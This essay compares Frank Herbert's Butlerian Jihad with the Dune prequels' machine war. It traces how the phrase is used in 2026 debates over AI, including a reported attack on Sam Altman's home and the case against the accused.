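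One contributor to *Dune notes* calls this a "blatant & irreconcilable contradiction". It is hard to explain away, because Daniel and Marty are talking alone, with no one to deceive. Until then, readers who disliked Omnius could treat the prequels as an optional extra about the remote past. Now two books sold as the completion of Frank Herbert's own plan made Omnius the solution to the last mystery he had left.

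According to Brian Herbert, the outline came first. He wrote that once he and Anderson had found it, they knew where his father "had been headed" and could weave the prequels into a grand finale. Critics suspect that the two instead bent the finale to fit villains they had already invented. Siona's vision gives the authors some support, since it makes killer machines a plausible final enemy. Publishing the full outline could settle the question. Anderson conceded in 2006 that even a good outline leaves much to the writer, and compared it to a road map, which is different from driving across the country.

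The ending of *Sandworms of Dune* is closer to Frank Herbert's ideas than its villains are. Erasmus lets Duncan Idaho choose between destroying one side and healing both. Duncan merges his mind with the robot's and sets out to make humans and machines live together. This breaks the commandment but agrees rather well with Herbert, who wrote *Without Me You're Nothing* and did not think tools were the problem.

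### The readers

Hostility to the new books began well before they made Daniel and Marty robots. In the Amazon interview, Anderson says that an internet group of 60 fans posted 60 one-star reviews and announced that they did not have to read the books: "I was the Dummy of Dune and Brian was the Anti-Christ." Such critics are easy to dismiss, but his story is no answer to those who had read the books and objected to what was in them. Brian Herbert was more modest in the same interview. He said the prequels were not as good as his father's writing but were as good as anyone could do at the time, and added, "We're not going to milk this." By 2023 he and Anderson had published fifteen prequels and two sequels.

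Other early critics were harder on the whole series. A commenter on Slashdot's *The Legends Of Dune* (2002) called Anderson a hack, but also thought only Frank Herbert's first two Dune books were worth anything. By contrast, a fan responding to the trilogy in *Answers... and Yet More Questions* (2005) enjoyed watching the sorceresses and a trading company turn into the Bene Gesserit and the Spacing Guild, and found the differences from the original novels fascinating.

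The complaint was still current in February 2026, when a blogger who had read each of the six originals at least three times finally tried *The Butlerian Jihad*. The review, *Star Wars stole from Dune; now Dune steals from Star Wars*, compares the book to a Star Wars novelisation, citing its rebellion against armoured overlords and a hero whose father is one of them. The blogger prefers *The Dune Encyclopedia* but expects to finish the trilogy.

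The critics are right about motive. Whenever Frank Herbert explains the Jihad, he writes about dependence, lost judgment and religious feeling, and never mentions a machine empire. But his text leaves room for the prequels' version of events. He does not say who struck first, whether the conscious robots resisted, or what anyone except Abulurd did at Corrin, and he may never have decided. DiTommaso repeats a story from Walter Meyers, who worked on the encyclopedia, that McNelly once asked Herbert about a contradiction in the lifespans of his emperors and Herbert replied that it had simply not occurred to him.

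## The Butlerian Jihad in arguments against AI

The dispute over which version of the Jihad is canonical has made little difference to people who use the phrase in arguments about actual AI. They mostly use it as a short name for the idea that humanity could refuse to build thinking machines, and the story includes a commandment they can quote. Their uses range from mild warnings to calls for a mass movement, and many are jokes.

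### Warnings, programmes and a boycott

*Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'* (Pethokoukis, 2026) quotes a 2014 Twitter post by Elon Musk, from before he began building advanced AI himself: "Dune series by Herbert also brilliant. He advocates placing limits on machine intelligence." Musk treats a law in the novels as their author's advice. Frank Herbert gave that law to a feudal empire he did not hold up as a model, and he liked home computers enough to write a guide to them. But he did worry about people who let machines judge for them, so Musk is broadly right. "Limits" is a much weaker word than anything in the commandment, and a person who wants limits can build AI without contradiction.

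The journalist Michael Cuenco called for more than limits on AI in his 2023 essay for the magazine Compact, "We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I." The essay presents a real Butlerian revolt as "an opportunity to forge a new class truce" among everyone who stands to lose from AI, against those who stand to profit. According to Pethokoukis, Cuenco also wants policymakers to make preventing human-level AI "an explicit objective". He opposes the owners of the machines, much as the Bene Gesserit elder in *Dune* blames "other men with machines" for enslaving people. His coalition would have the same reason to exist if a perfectly obedient AI took most people's jobs and made its owners rich.

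The AI critic and podcaster Émile P. Torres used harsher language in a 2026 post on X. Answering people who expect a "posthuman" future to arrive without resistance, Torres predicted that masses in the streets would fight its elite in "a bloody-if-need-be Butlerian jihad". Torres was forecasting a revolt rather than calling for one, but arguments that invoke the jihad rarely mention blood.

Settecase (2024), in *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?*, asks for something far gentler. The essay's answer is "yeah, we do—or we will soon", but its subtitle suggests only that it might be time to shun generative AI, which produces text and images. Settecase separates "strong" AI, which would be conscious, from "weak" AI, which would not, and general AI from narrow AI, which is good at one task. Settecase thinks narrow, unconscious systems are already doing damage, although science fiction usually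 frightens people with machines that are both conscious and general.

In *Dune*, after Paul quotes the Jihad's commandment against thinking machines, Reverend Mother Mohiam tells him it should have forbidden making a machine "to counterfeit a human mind". A chatbot that imitates human writing without any inner life is a better example of such a counterfeit than a conscious robot would be. Settecase takes her main point to be that evil people with machines are more dangerous than evil machines. A personal boycott does little to stop such people, because they can keep using the machines while everyone else abstains.

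By the autumn of 2026, "Butlerian Jihad" was also used loosely for protest against AI in general. In the podcast episode *Whither the Butlerian Jihad?* (CounterVortex, 2026), host Bill Weinberg welcomes the spread of protests and some victories, but regrets that other opponents of AI have turned to "counter-productive adventurism". He credits Samuel Butler and Frank Herbert with predicting humanity's predicament.

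### The pope declares the Jihad

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, a formal papal letter on Catholic teaching. McBryde (2026) describes in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun* how users on Instagram and X seized on the letter as an anti-AI manifesto and announced that the pope had finally declared the Butlerian Jihad. McBryde had planned to call the essay "Who Will Declare The Butlerian Jihad?" but had to change the title.

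The joke that Pope Leo had declared a Butlerian Jihad works because the ban in *Dune* comes from the Orange Catholic Bible, and the head of the actual Catholic Church seemed to be issuing the same ban. It is poor evidence of what Leo wrote, because a pope can criticise how people use a technology without asking anyone to destroy it, and a meme is too short to convey that difference. The joke was still circulating on 2 October, when *Pope Declares Butlerian Jihad* (2026) appeared on a programming humour site.

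### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It started a small fire on a metal gate and injured nobody, according to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). The authorities allege that the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. They say that within an hour he was hitting the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair, and that he told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him and recovered incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document about "our impending extinction".

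Moreno-Gama had used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" on a public Discord server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. Longview Investigations, a team of journalists who had interviewed him in January, knew him as "Butlerian Jihad" on the server of another group, Stop AI.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". According to the statement, the suspect had joined PauseAI's server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators found one message ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in the group and took part in none of its events or campaigns, and PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues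 realised that investigators might want them.

*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a message he posted on PauseAI's server in December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Many peaceful campaigners could have written that, but it is harder to find an innocent reading of his question to Stop AI about whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting there after being told firmly that it would.

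None of this shows that a novel led him to violence. Moreno-Gama told the Longview reporter that what "really got me into it" was the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, who warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The reporter mentions *Dune* only in an aside, saying that Moreno-Gama is "apparently" a fan. His username may have been a declaration of belief, but he may also have chosen it because it sounded good, and he used it in forums where most readers would get the reference.

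In Goldman's article, the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt instead blames the campaigners, arguing that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Moreno-Gama's own account of his influences gives this argument more support than the theory about *Dune* has. But many people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone, and a listener's violent reaction does not make a warning false. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, tells Goldman that it is a mistake to confuse groups seeking regulation with those that want to eradicate technology by force.

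His mental health may also matter. At a hearing in July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment. The Longview reporter who interviewed him in January, ten weeks before the attack, found him earnest and cogent. In that interview he played down the idea of killing Altman, saying "one person is not really gonna do that much of a dent." But his mental state may have been different on the night of the attack.

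Moreno-Gama faces federal and state prosecutions. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) announces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, and alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill OpenAI's chief executive. In the state case, he pleaded not guilty on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police were also trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might be a co-conspirator. On 8 July a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) adds that he has a diagnosis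 that could qualify him for treatment instead of trial, but that his lawyers were not pursuing this for now.

### The wrong reading, or the wrong book

McBryde winced on learning the username, having predicted that the Butlerian Jihad would become political vocabulary and that violence would follow. In the essay, McBryde tries to reclaim the phrase, arguing that the Jihad is a story about domination, "a war on technocracy, not technology", and that anyone who quotes the commandment as a slogan against AI is reading scripture like a fundamentalist. On this view, even the elder who explains the revolt to Paul is an unreliable source, since her order benefits greatly from the hierarchy the Jihad left behind. McBryde also cites Odrade's thought about "mob motivation" in *Chapterhouse: Dune* and concludes that Frank Herbert ended up warning against moral panic.

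This is a good reading of the elder's speech, and it gives the left a reason to care who owns AI. But McBryde overstates it by claiming that the revolt's target "was never the tools". Frank Herbert's glossary and Leto both include the machines themselves among the targets. The society that follows also keeps its aristocrats and bans its computers, which would be strange if the revolt had opposed only technocracy. McBryde also weakens the essay by describing the firebombing as "the first blow in the Butlerian Jihad", which gives one man's alleged crime the historical importance he claimed for himself with his username.

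Pethokoukis, a writer who favours faster economic growth, complains that AI "doomers" took their script from Frank Herbert's *Dune*, and recommends Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels of the early 1950s instead. In these, Hari Seldon uses a mathematical science of mass behaviour to predict the fall of a galactic empire and the crises that will follow it. Each crisis looks as if it could be fatal, but deeper forces are already leading towards recovery, and the worst danger is that frightened people will act rashly. Pethokoukis sees America in a similar position after two decades of slow growth. Advanced AI could speed up the economy even if it never surpasses human intelligence, and he fears what another decade or two of stagnation would do to politics.

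This advice makes sense for Seldon's followers, who can keep their nerve because he has calculated that the crisis will pass. Nobody has done that for AI, and if advanced AI really could kill everyone, patience might be the rash choice. Pethokoukis is right that *Dune* cannot show whether the danger is real, but neither can *Foundation*.

Pethokoukis also presents a bill in Congress as a real-world version of the novel's commandment. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would "permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI". The comparison is his own, and he quotes neither sponsor on *Dune*. A legislator can want to ban superintelligence simply out of fear that nobody could control it. The bill is also much narrower than the commandment, because it covers machines that surpass the human mind, while the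 commandment forbids machines like the human mind. Cuenco's proposal to prevent human-level AI is a closer match.

Some years earlier, Branwen had explained in an online exchange why *Dune* hardly comes up among people who study AI risk, which makes it doubtful that they got their ideas from it. The exchange began with an essay that used the Jihad as a metaphor for the case against automation in general. Branwen objected that Frank Herbert barely describes the revolt, that it targeted people who used machines, and that AI researchers worry about entirely different scenarios. The essayist replied that the books contain evidence for both readings.

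Branwen then offered a more interesting explanation of why the ban covers even simple computers. In this account, Frank Herbert thought that people who rely on machines to think for them stop growing. They may live comfortably for thousands of years, but eventually a plague, a war or some danger nobody foresaw will arrive, and they will be unable to adapt. The Jihad is therefore about human extinction after all, though the machines need not kill anyone. Under Branwen's reading of the rule, a forklift is acceptable because no human could lift two tons, but a computer that plans the economy is not, because it replaces human judgment.

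This version of the Jihad is probably the most relevant to present-day AI. It would be a reason to object to an assistant that makes all of its user's decisions, even if the assistant were safe, honest and owned by a charity. It is also hard to turn into a law, because the same program can train one person's judgment and replace another's.

### How much of this comes from the 2004 novel

People who invoke the Butlerian Jihad in arguments against AI almost never mention Omnius, Erasmus or Corrin. They quote the commandment and the elder's speech, both of which are in *Dune*, and credit Frank Herbert. McBryde dismisses Brian Herbert as a "literary failson" and sets his books aside. Yet the plot of *The Battle of Corrin* has material that campaigners could use. Omnius's many copies would suit people who worry that an AI system might copy itself beyond anyone's reach, and the leaky blockade of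 Corrin could illustrate the limits of containment.

There are a few faint traces of later books. Settecase writes that the revolt is named after "the guy who started" it, whose surname was Butler. *Dune* has no such person, and the Butlers of the later books, Jehanne and Serena, are women, so Settecase may well have picked up the idea second-hand. Pethokoukis links the phrase to its entry on Dune Wiki, which covers the prequels as well as the original novels. A reader who follows the link to learn what Frank Herbert meant can easily conclude that he was referring to Serena Butler.

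Press explainers can have the same effect. Denis Villeneuve's films have barely touched on the revolt, so journalists explain it whenever a new one is due. *Dune’s Butlerian Jihad and the future of AI* (Villar, 2026), published on the Philippine news site INQUIRER.net after the studio released a teaser for the third film, says that the series treats AI differently from other science fiction films. SlashFilm's explainer also repeats the prequels' story, though it confuses the two Butlers.

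The television series *Dune: Prophecy* (2024) has probably done more than any article to spread the prequels' version. It draws on *Sisterhood of Dune* and takes place after a war in which humans overthrew the thinking machines. Its main character, Valya Harkonnen, hates the Atreides because history remembers her ancestor Abulurd as a coward in that war, a grievance that comes from *The Battle of Corrin*. Viewers see little of the war, but they learn the consequences of the novel's last battle without having read it. A person who says "Butlerian Jihad" after watching the series may well be picturing a war against machines that ruled humanity, and may never have heard of Omnius.

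The prequels' war also fits the fear that AI will exterminate people better than Frank Herbert's does. But people who fear extinction did not necessarily get the idea from Omnius. Yudkowsky and others make the case for that fear without relying on *Dune*, and killer machines were a familiar subject long before 2004. Pethokoukis thinks the *Terminator* films have done more to shape public opinion, and cites a September 2026 poll in which 63% of Americans said AI could one day destroy humanity.

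### What the slogan leaves out

People who cite the Jihad as a model seldom mention the captives who die in the Great Purge or the medical equipment that Rayna Butler's followers smash. Most of them are thinking of Frank Herbert's revolt, so they need not account for deaths that his son and Anderson invented. It would be especially unfair to hold the Purge against Settecase, because readers can give up chatbots without causing any deaths.

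But the novel raises the question of who would be harmed by a ban, which supporters of a real one would have to answer. The Great Purge mainly harms the slaves whom the war was meant to free. Cuenco's class truce is likewise meant to protect people who would lose from AI, but a ban might hurt some of the same people, for instance by delaying a treatment they needed. Slow growth, which worries Pethokoukis, is another possible harm, though a supporter of a ban can accept this and still think that the danger from AI is worse.

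The scope of the ban is also a problem, because the commandment does not define "the likeness of a human mind" and Rayna's followers make a convenient exception for spaceships. Sanders and Casar avoid this problem by proposing to ban only superintelligence, and Settecase by singling out generative AI. Their proposals are more careful than the Jihad, so the comparison makes them sound more extreme than they are.

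Abulurd might be a better symbol for peaceful campaigners, because he wanted the machines beaten but would not sacrifice the hostages. However, he is probably too obscure to be much use in a campaign.
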